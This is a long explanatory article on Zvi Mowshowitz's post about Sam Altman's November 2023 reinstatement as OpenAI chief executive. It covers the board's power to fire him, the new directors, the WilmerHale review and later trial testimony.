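# Zvi Mowshowitz's "OpenAI: Altman Returns": the 2023 reinstatement, the new board and what followed

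## The settlement of November 2023 and the post about it

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Altman Returns* (2023) is a newsletter post about the end of a leadership crisis at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Twelve days later Altman was formally back in the job, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were off the board. Mowshowitz collects the official statements that accompanied this settlement, comments on each, and argues that OpenAI needs a board able to fire its chief executive.

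Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that started with rationality, moved to Covid and is now mostly about AI. In *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*, his guide for new subscribers, he counts himself part of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason carefully and who often worry about advanced AI. He writes there that AI will kill everyone unless people solve several extremely hard problems on the first try.

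### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AGI research cost more than donors were giving, so in 2019 OpenAI added a business that could take investors' money.

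By 2023 a charity, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the operating company, OpenAI Global, LLC, and the charity's board governed the whole structure. Microsoft held a minority stake in the operating company, and employees and other investors held their share through a holding company. Investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their investment, and any profit above that cap would go to the charity. OpenAI warned them that they might never make any money.

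Nobody outside OpenAI's board could elect or replace its directors, as shareholders can in an ordinary company. The directors chose their own successors, and under the bylaws a majority could remove any other director in writing, without notice or a formal meeting. A faction that held a majority for a single day could therefore make it permanent. The board had little say in daily business, though. Apart from choosing its own members, its main power was to appoint or dismiss the chief executive. It could also decide when OpenAI had built AGI, which mattered commercially because Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point.

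Three directors left during 2023 and nobody replaced them, which left a board of six (the old board). The three from OpenAI were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

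### From the firing to the new board

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples. They also announced that Brockman would lose his position as chair but keep his job at the company. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (mjtsai, 2023) reproduced the announcement that day. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

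Talks about Altman's return began the next day. He has said that some directors called him on Saturday morning to ask whether he would consider coming back, and that the idea was theirs. Mowshowitz reports this version without endorsing it, writing that outsiders can believe it or not but do not know whether it is true.

By Sunday 19 November Murati was trying to rehire Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Two other technology executives had reportedly already turned the job down, and so had Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, who also refused to discuss a merger. That evening Altman agreed to join Microsoft, according to his statement quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman To Return as OpenAI CEO* (2023). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered him and Brockman a new AI research team that their colleagues could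 also join.

On Monday OpenAI's staff began signing a letter in which they warned that they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Of about 770 employees, 745 eventually signed. Sutskever was one of them, and wrote publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions" (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*). It is hard to tell how many would have left. In *OpenAI: Leaks Confirm the Story*, a follow-up from December 2023, Mowshowitz points out that the letter used the word "may" and so committed nobody, and he discusses a Business Insider report that many employees did not want to work at Microsoft. He guesses that most signed with enthusiasm and that a good number of the later signatories felt they had little choice.

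Late on 21 November, already the 22nd in much of the world, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return under a new board. Willison (2023) preserved the short message. The parties still had details to work out, and the return became official on Wednesday 29 November, when OpenAI published messages to staff from Altman and the new chair. Metz (2023) reported it that evening in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*. Everyone's positions had changed as follows.

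| Person | Before the firing | From 29 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Director and chief executive | Chief executive, no board seat |
| Greg Brockman | Chair and president | President, no board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Director and chief scientist | No board seat, future role under discussion |
| Helen Toner | Director | Off the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Director | Off the board |
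| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Director |
| Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce | None | Chair |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury Secretary | None | Director |

Murati went back to being chief technology officer. Microsoft, which had learned of the firing only at the last moment, got a non-voting observer on the board. Altman accepted an independent review of the events. The new directors were to oversee the review and recruit more members. The technology writer John Gruber (2023) passed on reports that the three directors' main task was to appoint a board of up to nine, and that both Microsoft and Altman wanted seats on it. He added that D'Angelo stayed so that the old board would have some representation. On 29 November, Taylor did not say how many directors there would be.

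From the staff's perspective, little had changed. Altman told them that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, and Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* described the result as "a barely modified status quo". The main change was to the board, so Mowshowitz spends most of his post on it.

### When Mowshowitz wrote the post

*Altman Returns* responds to the formal installation of 29 November rather than to the agreement in principle eight days earlier, though both events put Altman back in charge under the same three directors. Mowshowitz opens by writing that the new board is in place "as of this morning", and he reproduces the statement with which Toner resigned on 29 November. The post therefore dates from that day at the earliest, and more likely from the 30th, because Altman's and Taylor's messages went out to staff only in the afternoon of the 29th.

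It is the third post in a series. In the first, *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, Mowshowitz compiled what was known while the outcome was still open and deliberately held back his interpretation. He gave that in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, dated 22 November, hours after the agreement in principle. In *Altman Returns*, he tells readers of the earlier two posts that nothing in it should surprise them. In *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, from March 2024, he still names *The Battle of the Board* as the central statement of his view and lists the other two as sources of further information. Anyone who reads *Altman Returns* alone will miss the explanation of the firing that its comments rely on.

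### The explanation it assumes

Mowshowitz's *The Battle of the Board* describes a long struggle for control of OpenAI that reached a crisis when Altman tried to change the board's membership. In his account, Altman wanted OpenAI to work, for the time being, much like a large technology company, shipping products quickly in partnership with Microsoft, with a board that would not interfere. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo wanted more caution. Sutskever was between the two camps. He was worried about safety, but Altman believed Sutskever would never back an attempt to fire him.

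The immediate occasion was an academic paper, *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner and two co-authors published in October 2023. It covered how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI, and compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to a New York Times report of 21 November, Altman reprimanded Toner and told colleagues by email that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI at a time when the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. Senior figures, including Sutskever, then discussed whether Toner should go.

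Mowshowitz thinks the paper was trivial and the complaint a pretext. Altman and Brockman held two of the six board seats, and with Sutskever they would have had three votes. If Toner had left, three votes would have been a majority of five, enough to appoint new directors and secure permanent control of the board. On this reading, the other directors had a brief chance to act because Sutskever turned out to be willing to vote with them, and they took it.

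Mowshowitz criticizes how the board handled it. He writes that the board "utterly failed" to explain itself, and suggests this was because it had many small grounds for distrust but no single decisive one, and people who hear ten examples tend to judge the case by the weakest. Even Shear could not get a full explanation from the directors who had hired him. Mowshowitz thinks Shear's threat to resign if he didn't get one did much to bring about the compromise.

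In Mowshowitz's account, Altman and nearly all the staff were prepared to leave for Microsoft if the board stayed. The directors were prepared to let that happen rather than give Altman full control, and Toner reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Mowshowitz defends her remark, which many people took as proof of fanaticism, as a reasonable reading of a charity's duty, since the directors had no duty to preserve the business for its own sake. Neither side could save OpenAI without the other's consent, so they had to agree on a third party to hold power. Mowshowitz concludes that Altman did not get an "obviously controlled board", since D'Angelo had already voted to fire him once and Taylor and Summers had reputations of their own.

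The most common objection in the comments was that Mowshowitz had presented a false choice between firing Altman at once and watching him take over. These readers said the board could, for instance, have filled the empty seats with people it trusted, or called all six directors together and put its complaints to Altman before voting. One compared the argument to that of a manager who thinks the only alternative to firing an employee is to let that employee do anything. Defenders of the argument answered that Altman would have treated any such move as hostile and fought it from inside the company, with far more allies than the board had. Another reader worked out that a vote on Toner's seat would have ended three to three even with Sutskever on Altman's side, so she was in no danger and the board had no need to rush. That is right about a formal vote, but Altman could still have got her off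 the board by pressing her to resign. The majority against him was also fragile, as Sutskever showed by changing his mind within three days. None of this explains why the directors prepared so little for the reaction, and Mowshowitz does not defend them on that point.

Another commenter objected that Mowshowitz's whole account depends on the quarrel over the paper having caused the firing. The New York Times had reported the quarrel but had not stated that it was the cause, so the objection was fair on 22 November. Somewhat awkwardly for Mowshowitz, he told his readers in December to be wary of one of the reporters behind the story. Later reporting supports part of his account. By the time of *Leaks Confirm the Story*, several people had told journalists that Altman, in private talks, misrepresented other directors as favouring Toner's removal. Altman denied this but conceded that he had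 been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director off the board. There is therefore no longer any serious dispute that he made the attempt, but whether he misrepresented the other directors' views is still contested.

Whether it was the main cause is less certain. The Washington Post reported that senior employees had gone to the board that autumn with complaints about how Altman treated staff, which were unrelated to Toner's paper. The New York Times reported that Sutskever had been unhappy with Altman for some time before November, and Mowshowitz admitted that this made the board's haste harder to understand. He still stands by his version. In *OpenAI #12: Battle of the Board Redux*, he writes that anonymous sources have since confirmed it as "centrally true" and that reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal has settled most of the remaining questions. Sworn testimony has added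 more since then.

### What the post covers and what it leaves out

*Altman Returns* consists mostly of statements by Altman, Taylor, Summers and Toner, each with a short commentary. Toner wrote that the decision to fire Altman concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", and she denied wanting to slow OpenAI's work. Her statement fits the earlier explanation, a quarrel over control, much better than the popular story of a revolt by people afraid of the technology. Mowshowitz thinks it suggests that more details will come out.

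After the statements, the post argues for a strong board, makes some suggestions for the empty seats, and briefly discusses OpenAI's valuation and the criticism of "optics". Investors were about to buy OpenAI shares at a valuation of $86 billion, which the crisis had not changed. Mowshowitz considers such private valuations rather arbitrary but thinks this one was low, and says he would buy at that price if he could and if he thought it ethical. He does not think the valuation would have survived Altman's departure in the circumstances of November, but he believes OpenAI would have been worth more than $86 billion after an orderly succession. The investor Paul Graham had remarked that people who criticise "optics" are avoiding the question of whether an act was actually bad. Mowshowitz replies that looking bad can have bad consequences, as it did for the old board.

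Mowshowitz names two subjects that he leaves out. The first is Q*, an OpenAI research project. Rumours about it began on 22 November, when Reuters reported that some people at the company saw it as a possible breakthrough on the way to AGI. Other reports suggested that a warning about it had prompted the firing. Mowshowitz omits it because he does not believe it played a substantive part. The second subject is "how good or bad Altman has been for safety", and he gives no reason for omitting it.

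Mowshowitz covered both subjects in *AI #40*, his general roundup of the same week. There he calls Q* a real project whose promise he cannot see, and writes that Altman is far better on safety than the usual Silicon Valley chief executive but has also done a great deal to speed up AI development. *Altman Returns* offers some praise for Altman's public statements about the risk from AI and his frankness in telling people not to trust him, but does not assess his record. Mowshowitz expected the result of the settlement to become clear only gradually, once the review had reported and the new board's membership and behavior were known.

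## Whether the board could still dismiss the chief executive

Before the crisis, Altman often said publicly that OpenAI's board could fire him and that this was important. In November 2023 the board fired him, and within days he was on his way back. The central argument of *Altman Returns* is about what this showed about the board's power. Mowshowitz builds it from short comments by three other people, who disagreed.

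### Ord, Bensinger and Roon

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about risks to humanity's survival, thought events had "exploded the myth" that Altman was accountable to anyone. Ord pointed out that Altman tells people not to trust him, but said everyone now knew the board could not remove him. Choosing the chief executive was the board's main power, so if he was right, the charity controlled OpenAI only on paper.

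Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thought Ord had gone too far and that people should lower their estimate of the board's power only a little. In his view, people had learned only that the staff trusted Altman enough to resist a firing that came without good supporting arguments. The board never offered such arguments, so nobody found out whether they would have changed the staff's minds.

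An OpenAI employee who writes under the pseudonym Roon said that the board has a "red button" but must explain why pressing it benefits humanity, or employees, customers and business partners will revolt. Roon doubted that the staff could have agreed so unanimously to leave if the board had shown "even a modicum of respect or good reasoning". The bylaws were less strict, allowing four directors to dismiss Altman without giving anyone a reason. But OpenAI's value lay largely in employees who were free to leave, so in practice the directors needed the consent of many of them.

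Mowshowitz agrees with Bensinger and Roon. He thinks the old board botched the firing and that its members were "relatively easy rhetorical targets", however good their reasons were. He believes things would have gone differently with better execution and directors of more standing. If Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, who make up the initial board, all decided to fire Altman again, he thinks they would handle it very differently, and he would predict a very different outcome. He very much does not expect them to do so.

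That last remark deserves more space than Mowshowitz gives it. Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, could defend a firing in public better than a little-known academic could, but he and Taylor joined the board under a deal meant to bring Altman back. If directors would never dismiss a chief executive, their power to do so does little to check him.

### Supervision as the reason for the firing

Mowshowitz also endorses a point by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher. Outsiders take some comfort from knowing that a board supervises the chief executive. If he makes that supervision impossible, the comfort is false, and Critch thought it good and right for directors to "pull the plug" on the false signal. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that a board in that position has a duty to force a resolution even if the chief executive has done nothing else wrong.

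The directors explained themselves in much the same way. When Toner resigned, she gave supervision as the reason for the firing. The board had already said in a statement on Sunday 19 November, two days after the firing, that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise. Field (2026) quotes the statement in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, from evidence in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against Altman and the company.

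Toner and McCauley repeated the explanation under oath at the trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. McCauley told the court that the board's mandate was to oversee the profit-making business and that "our primary way to do that was being called into question", according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The board depended on management for information, and she said it had come to doubt what Altman told it. Altman rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest.

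David Schizer, a former Columbia Law School dean and a witness for Musk, took a view of a charity board's duties close to Critch's. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports his opinion that a board cannot accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer, and he assumed the facts they gave him were true.

Critch's argument implies that a board must force the issue, but not that it must dismiss the chief executive without warning. The argument also leaves out the consequences of losing. Three of the four directors who voted to fire Altman lost their seats, as everyone who has joined the board since knows.

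### Whether OpenAI could have carried on without Altman

In his message to staff on 29 November, Altman named seventeen colleagues and wrote that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". Mowshowitz notes that Brockman is not on the list, and infers that OpenAI would have been fine if everyone involved had chosen to continue without Altman.

A reader replied under the post that this was just a polite thing for a boss to say to a team, and that nobody else would be as good at raising money, which OpenAI probably still needed. The first point is right. Altman was thanking people who had just risked their jobs for him, so his praise is poor evidence of what they could do without him. The second is harder to judge, but money certainly mattered. Sutskever testified in 2026, about OpenAI's early years, that "if there is no funding, there is no big computer" (Courthouse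 News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*).

Murati, the first person on Altman's list and his immediate replacement, has since given a much darker account. At a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026, she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). The Next Web, in *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*, reports that she said the company would have "imploded" without her.

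Her statement does not contradict Mowshowitz's, because he was describing a case in which everybody agreed to carry on, while she was describing one in which nearly everybody was about to leave. She also did much to determine which case came about and, having reversed the decision, has an obvious interest in believing that the reversal was necessary. In *Battle of the Board Redux*, from 2025, Mowshowitz states the condition more openly, writing that OpenAI could easily have moved on under another chief executive had Altman "not threatened to blow up OpenAI".

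Mowshowitz's remarks on the $86 billion valuation depend on the same distinction between an orderly succession and the firing that took place. His point about "optics" is also relevant, because the old board's bad image helped turn the people it needed against it.

### Why the staff resisted

Bensinger attributed the resistance to faith in Altman. Later evidence suggests there were other motives too, and a better explanation might not have removed some of them.

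Money gave employees with shares to sell one strong reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of his candor. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more, from employees and other holders. On the weekend of the firing, The Information reported that the sale was in jeopardy, and that three former employees who had planned to take part expected it to fail or go ahead at a lower price. By Saturday night, with staff working to bring Altman and Brockman back, the sale looked safe again. After the agreement in principle, The Information reported that it was back on track. These reports don't prove why any particular person signed the staff letter.

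Others signed because they feared for OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Both demanded Altman's return, but their reasons for signing don't show much faith in him.

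Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, made that fear realistic. Nadella testified that he worried about a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). He also said that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons for firing Altman, and called the affair "amateur city".

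### Whether an explanation would have worked

Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025, in the same lawsuit, is the fullest account of how the firing happened. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it was not feasible until the departures of 2023, because most of the directors had been friendly with Altman. He told the three outside directors of his concerns, and when they asked for supporting material, he put together a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent the memo only to those three directors because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to make them disappear. He used a self-deleting email because he feared leaks.

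Much of Sutskever's deposition supports Mowshowitz's complaint about how the board carried out the dismissal. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had also wrongly expected the employees not to feel strongly either way, even though he had worked with them for years.

If the directors had published Sutskever's memo, Altman's allies could have attacked it for relying on unchecked accounts from Murati, who was the best person to answer them. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from her, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the people they concerned. For example, she reported that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had excused a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, from a safety review, but Sutskever never asked the general counsel about it. He said in his deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

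She eventually did so. In video testimony shown to the jury in May 2026, she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth about the legal clearance. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that she also agreed he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another. She said her concerns were entirely about management. Field reports that she had already given Altman a written list of complaints in September 2022.

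But in November 2023, Murati said none of this to the staff. According to Toner, she told the directors she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" their decision. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati could have done much to legitimize the decision herself by telling her team what she had told the board.

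Drawing on Keach Hagey's reporting, Mowshowitz wrote in *Redux* that the board kept quiet largely to protect Murati as its source, and that it did not tell even her why it had fired Altman. Her text messages suggest that it did tell her, though late. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, she wrote to Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She had already spent the weekend trying to get him back, and hers became the first signature on the staff letter. The explanation did not change her mind, even though she had supplied much of the evidence. This is only slight evidence against Bensinger's view, since he and Roon had in mind reasons that the whole staff could hear and judge.

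In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony*, from November 2025, Mowshowitz still thinks the firing would have worked, and Murati could have become chief executive, if those involved had been forthcoming from the start and had otherwise executed well. He blames the failure on the directors' silence, on Sutskever and Murati losing their nerve, and above all on Murati's refusal to back the board after she had started the process.

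In the same post, Mowshowitz quotes a defence of Altman by Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Achiam expects the record to show that Altman was "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most", and is upset by the extreme things people will believe about Altman. Achiam recently criticized some of OpenAI's legal tactics in public, so he is not a reflexive defender of the company. Mowshowitz replies that he too would not swap Altman for a generic replacement, but that Altman has a severe problem with lying and manipulation, even by the standards of his peers, and that Sutskever's testimony confirms it.

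Achiam wrote in 2024 that the old board meant well and owed everyone a clear explanation, but that the problems were not serious enough to justify the firing. Some employees would presumably have agreed in 2023 even if they had known all the facts. So the board might have given its reasons in full and still not persuaded enough people to meet Roon's condition.

### Whether a later board could do it

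By 2025 Mowshowitz had moved a long way towards Ord's view. He writes in *Redux* that Altman now effectively controls OpenAI, and that Altman's assurances that the board can fire him mean very little in practice. In the November post he estimates that it would take "a ten times worse set of behaviors" to get Altman into as much trouble again. Bensinger may still have been right in 2023, because a board can have real power, use it badly and lose it as a result, which is roughly what Mowshowitz thinks happened.

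Altman has conceded part of Ord's point. In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this its own kind of governance failure. According to California Insider, he added under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board. That describes the procedure accurately, but the directors rehired him while nearly all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave.

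Evidence since 2023 explains why the firing failed but doesn't settle whether a better-handled one would have succeeded. Nobody gave the staff a full account, backed by Murati and Sutskever, in the first hours, so Bensinger's question is still open. It is also unclear whether Microsoft would have made the same offer if Altman's deputies had publicly defended his dismissal. Mowshowitz's "ten times" is a guess. His prediction about Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo was never tested, because the three kept Altman in his job after the review.

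## The new directors and the review they oversaw

When Mowshowitz wrote *Altman Returns*, he could judge the settlement only by its three directors, two of them new, and the promise of an inquiry. So he read the directors' first public statements closely.

### Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo

Bret Taylor was Facebook's chief technology officer before his years at Salesforce, and he chaired Twitter's board when Elon Musk bought the company. Mowshowitz knew little about him. He thinks Taylor's message to OpenAI's staff does what a chairman's message should do, which shows only that Taylor knows the role. Taylor mentions safety twice, first as a field the board's members should cover and then as part of OpenAI's role in the world. Mowshowitz guesses that Taylor was new to the subject and did not yet know what was at stake, but he does not think Taylor was dismissive of it.

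Larry Summers became president of Harvard after leaving the Treasury, but had no known background in AI. He wrote on Twitter that he was excited and honored to join and repeated the priorities that Taylor and Altman had already announced. Mowshowitz writes that the statement has "exactly zero content".

Adam D'Angelo had also been Facebook's chief technology officer, before he co-founded Quora. He had voted to fire Altman, so he knew the case against him firsthand. D'Angelo's critics saw a conflict of interest, because Quora runs Poe, an app that offers chatbots from OpenAI and other companies. Altman told The Verge that he wanted customers represented on the board and looked forward to working with D'Angelo again, an answer Mowshowitz approves of.

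Taylor also promised to "enhance the governance structure", and Mowshowitz writes that this could be exactly what OpenAI needed or a rubber stamp. Altman told The Verge that designing good governance was "not a one week question". Mowshowitz was glad to hear it after a crisis full of artificial deadlines.

### Microsoft's observer and the empty seats

Mowshowitz was relieved that Microsoft would get only a non-voting observer, and he presumed that other investors would get no seats either. He gave no reasons, but a director chosen by an investor would have had divided loyalties on a charity's board. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its partnership with OpenAI.

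One of the two candidates the post discusses for the empty seats is Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator and chose Altman to succeed him there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed Graham and thought he had a good chance of working out the truth when it mattered. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that Graham clearly cares about his children. But he worries that Altman could steer Graham, and that Graham would treat OpenAI as an ordinary business even where he knew he shouldn't. He concludes that Graham would be a great choice if everyone counted him as one of Altman's allies.

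The other candidate was Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive during the last days of the crisis, whom Mowshowitz calls "a clearly great consensus pick". Altman had just thanked Shear for playing a constructive part in the settlement and praised his dedication to AI safety, so neither camp had an obvious reason to object. Mowshowitz also warns that appointing nine white men would be very unwise.

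### The directors added in March 2024

OpenAI announced four more directors on 8 March 2024, and neither Graham nor Shear was among them. Altman got his seat back. The other three were:

- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who had led product development at the biotechnology company Genentech and then run the Gates Foundation
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony
- Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, who had earlier run the Facebook app

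Mowshowitz had never mentioned any of the three newcomers on his blog, so he looked them up and asked several language models and his Twitter followers about them. In *The Board Expands*, he calls what he found "not good news". As far as he could tell, none of them understood AI technically or had ever expressed a view on existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. The old board had included Sutskever, Brockman and Toner, who could check what Altman told it about the technology and its risks. Mowshowitz thought D'Angelo might be the closest to such a person still on the board. Mowshowitz wanted at least one technical expert other than Altman and at least one strong advocate on existential risk, and he pointed out that a board of seven or nine had room for both without giving either control.

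Mowshowitz credits the new directors with the standing that the old board lacked and with having no known strong ties to Altman, so he did not think Altman could count on them in another crisis. In ordinary times, though, he expected these busy people to let Altman do as he liked. He thinks this would miss the point of a board, which is to control the company, decide whether to fire the chief executive and choose the next directors. Prestige and connections are useful, but he calls selecting directors mainly for them a trap.

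Mowshowitz had little to go on beyond official biographies and a few replies on Twitter. He acknowledges that people who have never spoken about existential risk may still take it seriously once somebody raises it, as he says the general public tends to. Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee who testified in 2026, had a similar worry about the earlier change of directors. Piedmont Exedra reports that she was concerned the people who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked their experience of AI safety. OpenAI partly filled this gap in August 2024 by adding Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who researches AI safety, to the board.

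### What the directors promised to investigate

Altman, Toner and Taylor each described the coming review on 29 November, in different words. Altman told staff that the three directors would be "overseeing an independent review of recent events". Toner wrote of "a full independent review to determine the best next steps". Taylor, whose board would be in charge of it, promised OpenAI's staff "an independent committee of the Board to oversee a review of the recent events".

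Mowshowitz found Taylor's version "weaker than I would like" and thought it made it more likely that the new board would not get a true explanation, or would not share one. He did not say which words bothered him, but the comparison suggests it may have been that Taylor called the committee independent but did not describe the review that way. Taylor also listed the review among the steps to "further stabilize" OpenAI, and a damaging report would have destabilized it. None of the three promised to publish anything.

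The committee consisted of Taylor and Summers. Leaving out D'Angelo made sense because he had taken part in the events under review. But Taylor and Summers were not complete outsiders either. In his message to staff, Altman thanked them, along with two others, for putting their lives on hold and doing "an incredible amount to support the mission" during the crisis. A finding that Altman had to go would also have undone the settlement that gave them their seats. Even a harsh report might have changed little. Platformer had written in November that it was unclear what the inquiry would have to find to justify removing Altman, especially in the eyes of the staff.

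After interviewing several law firms, the committee hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the work.

### What WilmerHale found, according to OpenAI

OpenAI published a summary of the findings on the day it announced the new directors. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, their advisers and OpenAI executives. It had briefed the committee several times during the review. Its main conclusion was that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board had led to the firing.

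WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had believed that dismissing him would ease internal management problems and had not expected it to destabilize OpenAI. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. Taylor said that "we have unanimously concluded" that the two were the right leaders. That "we" presumably includes D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman in November.

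WilmerHale's conclusion about Altman's conduct is narrow. A board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to do so, and OpenAI did not say whether WilmerHale thought the old board's reasons were good. WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November, in which the directors accused Altman of a lack of candor, "accurately recounted" their reasons, but the public did not learn whether those reasons were true. Fortune (2024) pointed out that OpenAI had not explained where the loss of trust came from.

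Mowshowitz has a stricter standard. He writes that a chief executive who lies to the board to subvert it "must be fired, full stop", and he still believed that Altman had done this by misrepresenting directors' views to one another. Fortune (2024) reports that Toner made the same accusation publicly in May 2024. If they are right, WilmerHale either missed the lie or did not think it required dismissal. OpenAI's summary is compatible with both, and also with Altman not having lied. On the day of the announcement, Altman apologized for how he had treated a former director who he believed was harming OpenAI, saying he should have shown "more grace and care". Mowshowitz took the director to be Toner and saw the apology as a sign that the quarrel with her had mattered.

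According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the old board did not fire Altman over worries about safety or security, the speed of development, the company's finances or what it told investors and customers. That finding covers only the directors' motives. Taylor went further on a press call that day, saying the review had found no evidence of financial or safety wrongdoing, according to the Washington Post. The difference mattered because the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was then examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors. However, Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior was not conducive to a safe environment for developing AI, as Wang (2026) reports in *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

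The finding that the directors had not expected trouble surprised Mowshowitz. If true, he writes, it looks in hindsight like a "truly epic error". In their defense, he notes that dismissed chief executives very rarely risk destroying the company to fight back, and that those removed at Uber and WeWork did not. He still thinks the directors should have known better. Altman had a reputation for winning such fights and no shares to lose, and his staff could easily leave. The directors also knew their position was weak and were unwilling to justify themselves.

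Along with the findings, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, new governance guidelines, a board committee on its mission and strategy, and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Mowshowitz doubted that a hotline could make up for a chief executive who discouraged people from passing on bad news.

### Whether it was a real investigation

Mowshowitz titled his section on the review "The Investigation Probably Was Not Real". His main evidence was that a person interviewed by WilmerHale told the Washington Post that the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. Many of the accusations against Altman were about how he treated people who crossed him. Mowshowitz reasoned that anyone who truly wanted to know about such conduct would have protected the witnesses, and that the committee "had no interest in a real investigation if we can avoid one".

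This is suggestive, but it rests largely on one anonymous witness. Some lack of confidentiality is also normal, because lawyers who run internal inquiries routinely warn employees that their client is the company and that the company decides what to disclose. The review involved more than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews, which suggests it was more than a formality. The criticism is stronger if it is about what the committee wanted to do with the answers.

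Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *An OA update*, just before OpenAI published the findings. The New York Times had reported that Murati and Sutskever were important sources of the old board's complaints, and Gwern considered who would gain from leaking this at the last minute. Gwern reasoned that Taylor and Summers had no need to, since they could put whatever they wanted in the report, and that people on the losing side would leak only if they expected the report to clear Altman. Gwern had also heard that WilmerHale offered no confidentiality and that the inquiry was limited to the firing itself, and concluded that Altman had won. OpenAI's summary describes a somewhat wider scope, including management and governance issues raised with the old board and others that WilmerHale identified itself.

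Gwern attached probabilities to several predictions. Those about control of OpenAI turned out as follows.

| Prediction | Gwern's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Altman is still chief executive on 1 June 2024 | 85% | He was |
| The new board includes Altman | 60% | It did |
| Sutskever leaves or has a clearly smaller role by the end of 2024 | 90% | He left in May |
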